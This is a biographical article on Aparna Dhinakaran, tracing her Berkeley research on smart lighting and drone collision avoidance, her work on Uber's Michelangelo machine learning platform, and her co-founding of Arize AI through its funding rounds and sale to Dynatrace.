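# Aparna Dhinakaran: from Uber machine learning engineer to co-founder of Arize AI

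## Berkeley education and published research

Aparna Dhinakaran is an engineer and a co-founder of Arize AI, a company that makes software for seeing how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in use and for testing whether their output is good. She is its chief product officer, according to Arize AI's biography, *Aparna Dhinakaran*, which lists articles of hers up to August 2026. In that month Dynatrace, which sells tools for monitoring software, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, and it had completed the purchase by 2 October. Her career in outline:

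- **To 2016:** studies electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and does research in two laboratories there.
- **2014:** summer internship at TubeMogul, an advertising technology company.
- **2015:** software engineer at Apple, while still a student.
- **2016 to 2019:** engineer at Uber, working mostly on machine learning infrastructure.
- **2019:** takes Monitor ML, a startup for monitoring machine learning models, through the startup programme Y Combinator. Around this time she also starts a doctorate in computer vision at Cornell University and soon goes on leave.
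- **2020:** co-founds Arize AI with Jason Lopatecki. Arize acquires Monitor ML.
- **2026:** Dynatrace buys Arize.

### Models, production and observability

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Suppose a taxi company wants to predict how many people will ask for a ride in a district at six o'clock. A programmer could write rules for Fridays, rain and football matches. With machine learning, the model is a formula, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in it until its predictions come close to the records of past evenings.

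Production is the live setting, where a model's outputs affect real users or decisions. Getting a model there takes a good deal of engineering. A data scientist in the laboratory can take time to clean stored records, but in production the same cleaning and conversion has to happen on data that arrives second by second. Other programs have to be able to find the model and get an answer quickly, and someone has to retrain it when conditions change.

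Observability means collecting and analysing enough data from a running system to find out what it is doing and why it fails. In ordinary software, engineers record events, response times, error counts and the path of each request through the system. For example, if an online shop's checkout slows down, an alert goes off and an engineer can trace a slow request to an overloaded database. A machine learning model can fail without setting off an alert, because a forecast of 40 rides looks the same whether the true number turns out to be 41 or 400.

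In a 2021 interview with James Le for the podcast Datacast, Dhinakaran said that software teams had Datadog and PagerDuty, two commercial monitoring and alerting products, but that nothing like them existed for machine learning. She was selling a product to fill that gap at the time, which is a reason to treat the word "nothing" with some care.

### The degree, the lighting project and student jobs

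In *From Developer to Successful Machine Learning Entrepreneur*, Dhinakaran told Mitra (2022) that she went to Berkeley because she liked mathematics, and that she graduated in 2016. On Datacast, she said she split her studies evenly between electrical engineering and computer science and grew more interested in the machine learning courses.

Her earlier research, on lighting in office buildings, was with Alice Agogino, a professor of mechanical engineering who runs Berkeley's BEST Lab. Dhinakaran dated her machine learning work on the project to 2013. *Sensor-Based Predictive Modeling for Smart Lighting in Grid-Integrated Buildings* (Basu, Caubel and colleagues, 2014), a resulting paper that lists her as an author, aimed to let building owners sell flexibility to the electricity grid by dimming their lights on request. Owners can promise this only if someone can predict how much artificial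 light the building will need. The usual approach is to put a light sensor at every lamp, which is expensive.

The team used fewer sensors and filled the gaps with predictions. They grouped conditions by sky and sun position and fitted a linear formula for indoor light within each group. A second model predicted the next day's daylight from forecasts of temperature, humidity and cloud. With two weeks of data from a building at NASA's Ames research centre, the first model predicted the light at seven workstations with 80 to 95 percent accuracy, and the second reached about 92 percent. The test was small, and two weeks of data cannot cover all seasons.

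Dhinakaran is the fifth of seven authors on the 2014 paper, and the project was under way before she was listed as an author. *Inverse Modeling using a Wireless Sensor Network (WSN) for Personalized Daylight Harvesting* (Paulson, Basu and colleagues, 2013) had already described a piecewise linear model of indoor lighting. That paper lists Agogino as an author but not Dhinakaran. The 2014 paper is good evidence that she worked on a machine learning project with real hardware as an undergraduate, though it gives little indication of which part was hers.

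Dhinakaran first worked with a production system during her internship at TubeMogul. She worked on detecting click-bots, programs that imitate people clicking on advertisements so that advertisers pay for an audience that does not exist. Some seven years later, she recalled on Datacast that building the algorithms took about a month and putting them into production took the rest of the summer. That experience fits the direction her work took afterwards. Lopatecki, her later partner at Arize, co-founded TubeMogul.

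The details of her job at Apple are less certain. Arize's biography lists Apple, without dates, between Uber and TubeMogul among the places where she was a machine learning "engineer and leader". *Aparna Dhinakaran*, a profile on the recruitment site Weekday, lists her as a software engineer at Apple in Cupertino in 2015 and at TubeMogul in 2014. The profile is unreliable, since it credits her with a Cornell doctorate that she did not finish and places Arize in "the shopping space". But the 2015 date is plausible because she told Mitra that Uber was her first job after graduating. If the date is right, she was at Apple as a student, probably as an intern, and "leader" overstates her role.

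### The collision-avoidance paper

Dhinakaran also did research at Berkeley in the Hybrid Systems Lab of Claire Tomlin, who designs tools for air traffic and unmanned aircraft, according to CITRIS's *Claire Tomlin*. This work led to a paper on drones, *A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance*, which Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues (2017) presented at that year's IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. Their co-authors were Glen Chou, Jennifer Shih and Tomlin. It is a control theory paper and contains no machine learning. It addresses how to steer several aircraft through open airspace, with no lanes or right-of-way rules, so that they provably will not collide.

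Each aircraft in the paper's simulation flies at a constant speed and controls only how sharply it turns. It is described by three numbers, two for position and one for heading. A pair of aircraft also takes only three numbers to describe, because only their relative position and heading matter. The danger zone is the set of relative positions in which the two are closer than a fixed distance.

An aircraft at speed cannot turn on the spot, so once two aircraft are almost touching, it may be too late to avoid a collision. The engineers therefore need a set larger than the danger zone. This backward reachable set contains every state from which the other aircraft could force a collision whatever the first one did. Outside it, the first aircraft can always escape.

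Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is used to find the set. It starts with a function that is positive outside the danger zone and zero or negative inside. For each starting state, a computer calculates the function's lowest value along the path the two aircraft would follow if one steered as well as possible and the other as badly as possible. If that value is zero or less, the state belongs to the backward reachable set. The slope of the surface formed by these values also gives the best evasive turn at each point.

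The difficulty is covering "every possible starting state". The standard method lays a grid over the states and stores a value at each grid point. With 100 points per dimension, a pair of aircraft needs 100³ points, or a million. A third aircraft adds three dimensions, which raises the total to 100⁶ points, or a trillion. At eight bytes per value, storage grows from eight megabytes to eight terabytes. A fourth aircraft multiplies the total by another million. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at around five dimensions. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives the same limit for grids and uses a neural network method called DeepReach for larger problems.

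A year earlier, before Dhinakaran's name appears on this line of work, Tomlin's group had extended collision avoidance from two aircraft to three. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, kept the pairwise calculation, which takes little compute, and added a rule for who avoids whom. The pairwise solution guarantees only that an aircraft can avoid one other, so each aircraft is assigned at most one to avoid, and no two are assigned to avoid each other. A small optimisation problem picks the assignment with the highest score. With three aircraft in conflict, the scores favour a circle: the first avoids the second (36 points), the second avoids the third (25) and the third avoids the first (16). The best assignment always includes the 36-point pairing. Only two choices rule that pairing out, the first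 aircraft avoiding the third or the second avoiding the first, and any assignment containing either of them scores at most 34. Any other assignment without the pairing gains 36 points by adding it. The proof covers the other cases in the same way.

That argument works for three aircraft. For four or more, the method still runs, but the guarantee no longer holds. The 2017 paper instead assumes that a trustworthy method for N aircraft already exists and examines what must be true for one more aircraft, the "outsider", to join safely.

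1. The controller first enlarges each danger zone by a buffer. The buffer takes in every state from which two aircraft could reach the danger zone within a set exit time, so an aircraft at its edge still has time to leave, for instance by changing altitude.
2. It counts the aircraft that are in potential conflict, meaning close enough to another that evasion has to begin. If there are fewer than N, the existing method deals with them.
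3. If there are N, the one left over is the outsider. If all N+1 are in conflict, the controller tries the aircraft with the fewest conflicts as outsider and looks for one that it can prove safe.
4. The existing method plans paths for the other N and reports how long they need to reduce the conflict. Along those paths, the controller marks every place where the outsider would have to dodge two aircraft at once. This is the region to keep out of, because the pairwise solution covers only one.
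5. A quick test compares this region with everywhere the outsider could possibly fly in that time. If the two never overlap, the outsider can carry on towards its target and dodge a single aircraft if it has to.
6. If they do overlap, the controller computes a backward reachable set for the region. An outsider that starts outside this set has a steering rule that keeps it out of double conflicts.
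7. If the outsider is inside the set, there is no guarantee. It may still get past both aircraft with one manoeuvre. If it enters a buffer, it has to leave the airspace, and the existing method looks after the N that remain.

The procedure needs less computation because each set describes only one aircraft or one pair. In the simulation, the sets therefore have three dimensions, however many aircraft there are. But the method will sometimes declare a situation unsafe that a full calculation would have allowed.

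Dhinakaran and colleagues tested the procedure on four simulated aircraft, using the 2016 method for three of them. All four flew at speed 1 with a maximum turn rate of 1, a collision radius of 3 and an exit time of 2, in abstract units. In one scenario, the outsider's possible positions never touched the forbidden region, so it could fly freely to its target. In another, they overlapped, and the outsider steered away early while the other three resolved their conflict. In the hardest scenario, all four were in conflict. The controller chose one as the outsider, and the conflict ended without the outsider interfering with the other three.

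These are worked examples, and the paper reports no success rate, random trials or comparison with another method. The 2016 paper, by contrast, tested 200 random starts for each number of aircraft from three to eight and compared the method with plain pairwise avoidance. With three aircraft, every one reached its target without entering a danger zone, as the proof guaranteed. With more than three, the method did much better than pairwise avoidance.

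Speed is another weak point. Each reachable set took about a minute to compute on a laptop. This hardly matters for most of them, because the aircraft can carry the results as lookup tables. But the set in step 6 depends on paths that the other aircraft plan only once the conflict has begun, so it must be computed during the conflict, when a minute is a long wait. The authors recommend this step only where the hardware can do it in real time.

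The paper proves a conditional safety guarantee. If the outsider never enters the region of double conflict while the others resolve theirs, all N+1 aircraft are safe for that period. If it does enter, and then reaches a buffer, it can still get out without a collision. The proof assumes that the method for N aircraft works and announces its paths, that every aircraft moves exactly as its equations predict, that only one declares itself the outsider, and that leaving is always possible. It does not account for wind, faulty sensors or lost radio messages. Repeating the method does not give an unconditional guarantee for five aircraft, because the four-aircraft method it would build on is also conditional. The paper lists a guarantee for all scenarios as future work.

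### Authorship and the Berkeley AI Research statement

According to a note on the first page, Dhinakaran and Mo Chen contributed equally. That is a strong credit for someone who had only just finished a bachelor's degree, and much more specific than fifth place out of seven on the lighting paper. It is not clear from the note who had the idea of the outsider, wrote the proofs or programmed the simulation. Chen was more experienced. He had worked on these methods with Tomlin since at least 2015 and finished his doctorate under her in 2017, according to the Autonomous Systems Lab's *Mo Chen*. Much of the groundwork, including the pairwise calculation and the three-aircraft method, came from his earlier papers. In her modest account on Datacast, Dhinakaran always says "we" when she describes reading a lot of papers and having to prove that the vehicles would not collide.

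Arize's biography says that at Berkeley she "published research with Berkeley's AI Research group". Le introduces her with the identical sentence in *Model Observability, AI Bias, and ML Infrastructure Ecosystem with Aparna Dhinakaran*, so the two sources do not independently confirm the claim. In the interview that follows, Dhinakaran names the Hybrid Systems Lab and Agogino but does not mention Berkeley AI Research. The collision-avoidance paper names only Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, and credits the US Office of Naval Research for funding.

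The statement could still be loosely true. Robohub's *BAIR Blog* describes Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research as an umbrella for more than two dozen professors and their students, in fields that include robotics and planning, and a professor can belong to it while running a separate laboratory. Without evidence that Tomlin or Agogino was a member at the time, it is more accurate to say that Dhinakaran published with their laboratories at Berkeley.

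## Uber and Cornell in company documents and first-hand accounts

Dhinakaran joined Uber after graduating in 2016 and told Mitra she stayed for "close to three years". According to Arize AI's biography, she built several core platforms there, including Michelangelo, Uber's internal system for training, deploying and monitoring machine learning models. Uber has published enough about Michelangelo to check the dates and some of the credit.

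### Why Uber built Michelangelo

In its September 2017 post introducing the platform, Uber described how its teams had worked before. Data scientists built models with whatever tools they preferred, and separate engineering teams then wrote a one-off system to put each model into production. Nobody could train a model too big for a desktop machine. Teams had no standard place to store the results of training experiments, so the results were hard to compare. Work on a shared platform began in mid-2015. The platform launched in early 2016, according to *From Predictive to Generative*, Uber's 2024 history of it.

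Uber's worked example is the delivery time that customers see when they order a meal. The restaurant has to accept the order and cook it, and a driver has to get there, park, collect the food and take it to the customer. The model predicts the total from inputs called features, such as the time of day and how long the restaurant has recently taken to prepare a meal. It moves through Michelangelo in six steps:

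1. **Manage data.** A scheduled job calculates the restaurant's average preparation time over the past seven days and copies it to a fast database. The average for the past hour goes out of date sooner, so a separate program updates it as orders come in. Teams can publish features in a shared store, which saves others from calculating them again.
2. **Train models.** The user chooses a type of model, its settings, the data and the computing power, and the platform runs the job. It can train one model per city and fall back on a national model where the city's own is not accurate enough.
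3. **Evaluate models.** A team may train hundreds of models before it finds a good one. For each, the platform stores who trained it, when, on which data and with which settings, along with its accuracy.
4. **Deploy models.** The platform packages the chosen model with the instructions for preparing its features and copies the package to Uber's data centres. Training and production use the same instructions, so the model receives its inputs in the form it learned from.
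5. **Make predictions.** The food delivery service sends a request and gets a predicted time back. In 2017, 95 percent of answers typically came in under 10 milliseconds, even when the model had to look up stored features.
6. **Monitor predictions.** The platform can log a share of the predictions and later match them with what happened. If the model predicted 30 minutes and the meal took 45, the error was 15 minutes. Engineers can chart the average error and set an alert for when it gets too high.

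Matching predictions to outcomes takes time because the outcomes have to arrive first. In the conference talk *Michelangelo*, Hermann, the head of the platform, put the delay at about an hour. For outcomes that are hard to collect, *Scaling Machine Learning at Uber with Michelangelo* (Del Balso and Hermann, 2018) described a less precise check, which compares the current distribution of features and predictions with earlier ones. A change in distribution is called drift. For example, if the average predicted delivery time jumps from 30 to 50 minutes overnight, the cause may be a broken data feed or real delays from snow.

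Uber has published figures for the platform's size at several dates. The last two rows of the table come from Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* and conference slides by Uber (2026).

| Date | Use | Predictions per second |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Dozens of teams, about 10,000 shared features | Over 250,000 for the busiest models |
| November 2018 | Hundreds of use cases, thousands of models | "Millions" |
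| May 2024 | About 400 active projects, over 5,000 models in production | 10 million at peak |
| October 2025 | Over 400 use cases | Over 15 million at peak |
| 2026 | Not given | Over 45 million |

The early figures are imprecise. In the talk, given around the time of the November 2018 post, Hermann cited close to 100 use cases and about a million predictions per second. Even so, the platform grew quickly while Dhinakaran was at Uber.

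### Marketplace, the model store and manual troubleshooting

Dhinakaran started in Marketplace, the part of Uber that brings riders and drivers together. Marketplace needs forecasts of where people will want rides and where drivers will be, so that it can encourage drivers to move before a shortage develops. On Datacast, she said she first worked on a couple of product teams that applied machine learning, then joined a new team building a platform called MLaaS (machine learning as a service), "later known as Michelangelo". If the platform was still called MLaaS when she joined, she was on the team before September 2017, when Uber publicly introduced it as Michelangelo.

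She gave Mitra a slightly different version, in which some of what the machine learning teams built eventually became part of Uber's wider platform. Both versions can be right. According to Del Balso and Hermann, a Marketplace team made specialised tools that ran on top of Michelangelo, and the platform's engineers usually solved a problem for one team before offering the solution to the whole company. Dhinakaran also told Mitra that she spent some of her time on modelling and most of it on getting models into production.

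Of the problems she discussed on Datacast, she went into most detail about the model store, which saves trained models so that other services can find and deploy them. What needs to be saved varies greatly between models. A simple regression is a short list of numbers, one for each feature. A gradient boosted model is a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. A neural network has layers of connected units and may have millions of numbers. The team wanted one framework that could store all of them, with their settings, training data and structure, and keep working as Uber added more rides and models.

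One way to do this is to store each model as a file, without inspecting its contents, and attach a standard label with the owner, version, model type, city and accuracy. A service can then search the labels for, say, the most accurate demand model for Chicago, and fetch the file without knowing which kind of model it contains. Uber's Gallery system works this way, according to Azari and Ma's slides, *Gallery* (2020). Dhinakaran did not say how her team solved the problem.

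Dhinakaran became interested in monitoring because she had to find out why deployed models went wrong. She told Mitra that she had to answer for it if somebody complained that a forecast or a driver incentive was off. On Datacast, she said that data scientists searched for the cause manually, using dashboards and one-off scripts. They pulled records from production systems and tried to work out when the model had last been retrained, or whether a new model or data pipeline had disrupted something else. In BentoML's *AMA With Aparna Dhinakaran* (2022), she said that she "didn't have any tools to get visibility into my models" and that this was why she founded Arize.

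This is too strong a description of Uber as a whole. By September 2017, Michelangelo could log predictions, compare them with outcomes and send alerts, and Dhinakaran stayed for more than a year after that. But in its 2024 history, Uber acknowledged that many teams in the years to 2019 had measured accuracy only on historical data and ignored performance in production. As a result, they had little idea how well their models were working, and some models went stale. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Real-Time Forecasting @Uber Marketplace* (Sun and Yuan, 2018), a conference presentation, describes Marketplace's own forecasting platform, which Michelangelo's monitoring may not have covered.

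An alert also leaves engineers to find the cause of a problem and fix it. If a forecast for one district is suddenly twice what it should be, the cause could be a missing data feed, a model that nobody has retrained since the holidays or a new version released that morning. A chart of the error would look much the same in each case. Dhinakaran told BentoML that monitoring alone is like a red or green light, which shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it. Del Balso and Hermann wrote that broken data was the most common cause of problems in production.

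Uber later built more of the tools she had lacked. Its current monitoring system, Hue, compares live features with the training data and can break down the results by region. In 2025, Uber reported that it was detecting faults within hours that had once gone unnoticed for days. This report supports her account of the problem and is more persuasive than her own later statements because Uber was not selling her product.

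### The credit for Michelangelo and the "first" lifecycle system

Dhinakaran did not originate Michelangelo, so the claim that she "built" it needs qualifying. Engineers started on it in mid-2015, when she was still at Berkeley, and Uber launched it in early 2016. Uber's posts of 2017 and 2018 carry the names of Jeremy Hermann, the engineering manager, and Mike Del Balso, the product manager. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Del Balso's later company, calls him "one of the creators of Michelangelo" on its page *Kevin Stumpf*.

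These names do not show who wrote the software. Managers often write such posts, and a platform used by dozens of teams had many engineers whom Uber never publicly named. Dhinakaran's absence from the bylines is therefore weak evidence against her own statement that she worked on the platform. The conference series AI Engineer words its 2026 biography more carefully, saying that she "helped build" machine learning infrastructure at Uber, including Michelangelo, which fits the dates and her interviews.

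Arize was more specific in its funding announcement, reprinted by AIwire as *Arize AI Raises $19 Million Series A Financing for Machine Learning Observability* (2021), which says that Dhinakaran "led the design and development of Uber's first model lifecycle management system". Datacast's show notes use almost the same phrase, place her on the Marketplace Forecasting team and add that the system supported Uber's dynamic pricing. The similar wording suggests that both come from a biography supplied by Dhinakaran or Arize, so they count as one source. In the published highlights of the Datacast interview, she says that she joined a team but not that she led it.

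"First" is also hard to interpret. Managing a model's lifecycle means keeping track of it from training through deployment to retirement. Michelangelo did much of this, and by September 2017 it kept a versioned record of every model trained on it. The claim holds only if the system predates that part of Michelangelo, or if "first" means something narrower, such as the first system of its kind in Marketplace.

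Gallery is an obvious candidate for the system meant. Data Council, which hosted a talk on Gallery, says it manages models throughout their lifecycle. The slides by Azari and Ma also include Marketplace Forecasting as a case study. Before Gallery, the forecasting team had trouble storing and searching its models, identifying which model had produced a forecast, and deciding when to retrain. Afterwards, manual deployment time fell from two hours to zero, and automatic selection of the best model cut the average percentage error of forecasts by at least 10 percent. By 2020, Uber had more than a million individual trained versions of its models.

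Gallery closely resembles Dhinakaran's model store, but none of these documents links her to it. *Gallery* (Sun, Azari and Turakhia, 2020), the research paper on the system, does not list her as an author. Azari and Ma do not name her in their slides, and on Datacast she does not call the model store Gallery. The paper and slides came out after she left Uber, so they do not rule out that she worked on an earlier version. Chong Sun, the paper's first author, presented Marketplace's forecasting platform in 2018, so the two probably worked near each other, but this does not show that she worked on Gallery.

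There is at least one other candidate, ML Explorer, which Marketplace also built to automate machine learning workflows. Uber lists it among the tools that teams made outside Michelangelo. It is reasonable to accept that Dhinakaran worked on storing and managing models at Uber. Arize also claims that she led Uber's first system for this, but a statement from Uber or a former colleague is needed to confirm it.

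### Computer vision and fairness at Cornell

Dhinakaran told Mitra that before joining Uber she had an offer from a doctoral programme in computer vision, the field of getting computers to interpret images, but went to work first for financial reasons. Her research at Berkeley had led her to think that robots and autonomous vehicles were held back mainly by their poor ability to interpret what their cameras recorded. She also said that competing on the reality show *The Amazing Race* while at Uber had made her more willing to take risks, and she left the company for Cornell.

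At Cornell she worked under Serge Belongie, a professor of computer science, though only "very briefly", as she said on Datacast. In her account to Mitra, she was already at Cornell when she applied to Y Combinator. Since she entered its summer 2019 batch, she had probably left Uber by that spring.

Dhinakaran changed direction because of the interest at Cornell in whether models discriminate. A model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices in them. If a company hired few women, a model trained on its records may give women lower scores. Dhinakaran mentioned Rediet Abebe as one of the people at Cornell who made such questions part of the research.

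She found the research on measuring fairness far ahead of what companies could do. She told Mitra that, in her experience, people in industry were still struggling to get models to work at all. Her example was a company that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. To check the model for bias, the company has to compare its decisions for different groups of applicants, which requires a record of what the model decided and for whom. A company that cannot tell whether its model is working cannot make that comparison, however good the fairness measure is.

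The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but a record of decisions is only a start. Suppose it shows that the lender approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another. Someone still has to decide whether differences in income or debt justify the gap, and the lender may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Testers can also check for bias without any records by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ in a single detail. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not how many real applicants were affected.

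Dhinakaran told Mitra that it took her a while to realise that the problem at Uber was the same as the one at Cornell. She said this in 2022, as a founder explaining her company's origins, and people tend to tidy up such stories. But there is earlier evidence that she connected the two. Metacast's *Aparna Dhinakaran - Monitor ML* (2020), the description of a podcast episode from that February, lists bias among the topics of a conversation about Monitor ML.

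### Whether she left the doctorate

Sources disagree about how her time at Cornell ended:

- **On leave:** Arize AI's biography, which was still in use in 2026, and Le's podcast page both state in the present tense that she is on a leave of absence. AI Engineer also mentions a leave.
- **Quit:** When Mitra asked in 2022 whether she had quit the programme, she answered "Yes".
- **Completed:** The Org's *Aparna Dhinakaran*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, credits her with a doctorate in computer vision from Cornell.

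The last of these is wrong, since it contradicts both her own account and her company's. The 2021 funding announcement in AIwire calls her a former "Ph.D. candidate", which is also doubtful. American universities usually reserve that title for students who have passed their qualifying exams, and she was hardly at Cornell long enough to do so.

The other two descriptions are compatible, since a student who leaves to start a company may well take formal leave first and never return. Her answer to Mitra is the most direct evidence, and the Datacast notes already described Belongie as her "past" adviser in 2021. Only Cornell could confirm whether she is still formally on leave, but in practice she left the programme in 2019 without a degree.

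## Founding, funding and sale of Arize in company records

### Y Combinator and Monitor ML

Y Combinator gives young companies money and about three months of advice in return for shares. It takes them in batches, and each batch ends with a Demo Day, when the founders present to investors. Dhinakaran saw an advertisement for Y Combinator on LinkedIn and applied with only a few mock-ups of a possible product. She told Mitra that the application was due at midnight that night, but told Le that she had a day longer. Y Combinator invited her to an interview, and she spent the week on another mock-up. On the day of the interview, she learned that she had been accepted.

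Dhinakaran's brother Eswar, who also had a background in computer science, joined her as co-founder of Monitor ML. Product Hunt's *Monitor ML* (2019), the startup's launch page, dates the launch to 22 October 2019. In a note there, Dhinakaran compared the product to Mixpanel and Amplitude, which track how people use an app or website. Engineers could send Monitor ML measurements from a model during training and in production. It tracked them over time, related them to business figures and sent alerts through Slack. When Mitra asked whether she had customers after Y Combinator, Dhinakaran said she had a rough first version and some design partners, companies that try an early product and help shape it.

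Monitor ML was almost certainly in the summer 2019 batch. Dhinakaran told Mitra that "YC was 2019" and remembered Mixpanel's founder being in the same group. VCBacked's *YC S19 Companies* lists Mixpanel co-founder Suhail Doshi in that batch with a later startup. It also lists the founders of Hatchways and Lantern, whom Dhinakaran and Lopatecki recommended in a joint interview for Daso's *Startup Spotlight #24*. VCBacked does not list Monitor ML under that name, but it covers only 144 startups, while Y Combinator (2019) counted 175 at the batch's Demo Day. The next batch is too late, because applications were still open in late September 2019 and Dhinakaran had finished the programme before she teamed up with Lopatecki in early 2020.

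### Lopatecki and the new company

Lopatecki had much more business experience. He worked as a systems architect at Calix, founded Illumenix in 2008 and was chief strategy officer of TubeMogul from 2008 to 2016, according to Zonebourse's *Jason Lopatecki*. TubeMogul went public in 2014 and Adobe bought it in 2016. He then ran a machine learning team at Adobe, where a model would start making worse decisions while every system around it reported no problems. This account comes from Foundation Capital (2026), a venture capital firm that invested in both TubeMogul and Arize.

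While Dhinakaran was thinking about raising money for Monitor ML, Lopatecki was showing potential customers mock-ups of a similar product. She told Mitra that each of them kept hearing the other's name, until one of her mentors suggested they talk. They met for coffee and found they saw the problem in much the same way. According to Foundation Capital, they had first met years earlier, during her internship at TubeMogul.

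Foundation Capital's account of its part in Arize's founding has changed over time. *Introducing Arize*, its post on the company's launch, describes the two founders as working on the problem independently before joining forces. In *Arize AI Raises $38-Million Series B*, written about two years later, the investor says he helped Lopatecki "recruit Aparna and other founding engineers", which suggests that she joined somebody else's company. The earlier version fits her own account better, and the launch of Monitor ML in October 2019 shows that she already had her own company.

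Dhinakaran agreed when Mitra suggested that she and Lopatecki had merged their companies, and said that they "created a new company called Arize". She told Le that Arize ultimately acquired Monitor ML, the startup she had run. Both statements fit if she and Lopatecki founded a new company together and it then took over her old one. This is a practical way to merge because the new company gets the old one's software, and the old one's shareholders, who would have included Y Combinator, can receive shares in the new company. Lopatecki had seen something similar before at TubeMogul, which Dhinakaran said was also formed when two companies joined. Illumenix was probably one of them.

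All Global News' *Battery Ventures Leads $19M Funding for Arize AI* is less clear, saying that Dhinakaran, then chief executive of Monitor ML, joined Arize after the acquisition, though it still calls her a co-founder. None of these accounts gives a price or an exact date for the acquisition, so it is impossible to tell from them how much Monitor ML contributed to Arize apart from Dhinakaran.

### The first investment and test users

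Foundation Capital signed a term sheet with Arize in February 2020, setting out the main conditions of an investment before lawyers wrote the full contracts. According to the firm, Arize had no product or revenue at the time, and the first line of its presentation was "We Make AI Work". The firm presumably meant that Arize had no product of its own, since Monitor ML's product had been public for four months.

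The investors put in about $4 million. *Arize AI IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists $4.02 million and the date 18 February. Nasdaq Private Market's *Arize AI Stock* gives 12 February, and Foundation Capital's 2022 post gives March. The dates may refer to different steps, such as filing the papers and paying the money. On any of these dates, the investors committed within about three months of the founders joining forces.

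Before building the product, Dhinakaran and Lopatecki spent months showing mock-ups to machine learning engineers and asking what was missing. Dhinakaran found many of these engineers through cold emails and LinkedIn. She told Mitra that engineers' time was too valuable to spend on software before knowing who would want it. About 50 people asked to try the product. About six months later, in the summer of 2020, Arize released an early test version, and Dhinakaran met regularly with around 10 users. Some worked at financial technology startups and others on an AI team at a Fortune 500 company.

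Arize announced the seed investment in October 2020, according to AIwire. Foundation Capital announced the same investment in its launch post, which quotes one by Lopatecki, so Arize probably launched publicly that month too. Lopatecki was chief executive and Dhinakaran was in charge of the product.

The early uses she listed for Mitra were predicting ad clicks, detecting fraud, lending and forecasting demand. Fraud was a good place to start because a company loses money whenever its fraud model stops working, so the value of monitoring is easy to explain. The pandemic also helped. The investor Foundation Capital claimed in *Build AI Better* that the pandemic made every machine learning model obsolete "in an instant". That is an exaggeration, but a model fitted to how people shopped and travelled in 2019 could easily go wrong in 2020.

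### Funding rounds

Startups usually raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time. Forge estimated the valuations in the table from the company's certificates of incorporation. Each valuation includes the money raised in that round.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Estimated valuation | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2020, announced in October | $4 million | Foundation Capital | $13 million | Launch a product for monitoring models in production |
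| Series A | September 2021 | $19 million | Battery Ventures | $80 million | Expand operations and business reach |
| Series B | September 2022 | $38 million | TCV | $169 million | Scale the machine learning observability platform |
| Series C | February 2025 | $70 million | Adams Street Partners | $400 million | Make language models and agents work reliably at scale |

The stated purpose of the Series A comes from FinSMEs' *Arize AI Raises $19M in Series A Financing*. In its post on that round, Arize AI said it would help companies that lacked the in-house tools of Google, Facebook or Uber. The stated purpose of the Series C comes from Arize AI's announcement. The stated purpose of the seed round is less reliable because it comes from Exa's *How Much Did Arize AI Raise?* (2026), an automatically compiled directory.

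TexAu's *Arize AI* gives total funding of $131 million, which matches the sum of the four announced amounts. Forge gives $130.37 million. The difference is mostly rounding, since Forge lists the Series C at $69.14 million and Arize announced $70 million.

Forge also lists a smaller class of shares in each round after the seed, sold 20 percent below the main price in 2021 and 2022 and 10 percent below it in 2025. Such a discount usually goes to investors who put in money earlier and agreed to take their shares at the next round. If that happened here, Arize received about $23 million of the total before the rounds in which Forge lists it.

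Arize may also have raised a fifth round. Exa, citing Forge, lists a $100 million Series D in April 2026, led by Capital One Ventures and Evolution Equity Partners. That would bring total funding to $230.37 million, exactly $100 million more than Forge's earlier figure, so Exa may well have taken the total from a later version of Forge's page. But Exa also notes that Arize did not announce the amount or the investors. Unless Arize or one of the investors confirms the round, $131 million is the safer total.

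Much of the early money came from people who already knew Lopatecki. Foundation Capital had invested in TubeMogul in 2010. Brett Wilson, who co-founded TubeMogul with Lopatecki, also invested in the seed round, and Forge's *Arize AI stock* lists Wilson on Arize's board for Swift Ventures. Datadog and PagerDuty were among the Series C investors. Dhinakaran had once told Le that machine learning had no equivalent of their products.

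### From predictive models to language models

Arize raised its Series B for tools to monitor predictive models, such as those for fraud or demand. OpenAI released ChatGPT about twelve weeks later, at the end of November 2022, and many companies began building on large language models. These models generate text and can be made to use tools. Foundation Capital describes four changes that followed for Arize:

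- **Models:** customers stopped training their own and paid to use other companies' models.
- **Buyers:** the person choosing the tool was now more often an AI engineer building an application than a data scientist.
- **Failures:** Arize had looked for drift in a model's inputs. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and some of them may be bad.
- **Measurement:** a delivery forecast can be compared with the actual delivery time, but a customer service reply has no single correct version. Somebody has to decide what a good reply is and then test for it.

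The firm wrote this on the day the sale was announced, when it had good reason to make the change look well planned. "Stopped" is also too strong, because many companies still train models to detect fraud. But Arize's own announcements also show the change of direction. In 2021 the company wrote about machine learning models in critical business applications, and in 2025 it wrote about making language models and agents reliable.

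Arize's most visible step was launching Phoenix, a tool for tracing and evaluating language model applications. Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability* (2024), which introduces an interview with Dhinakaran, dates the launch to April 2023. Phoenix is open source, so anyone can read its code and run it on their own machines without paying Arize.

Giving software away can make business sense when engineers choose their own tools. An engineer can install Phoenix in an afternoon without asking for a budget or talking to a salesperson. If the application grows and the employer wants a managed service, Arize can offer its commercial product, Arize AX, to a team that already knows the company. The risk is that many users may never need to pay. Arize has not published how many Phoenix users became customers, but Dynatrace listed Arize's standing with open-source developers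 among its reasons for buying the company.

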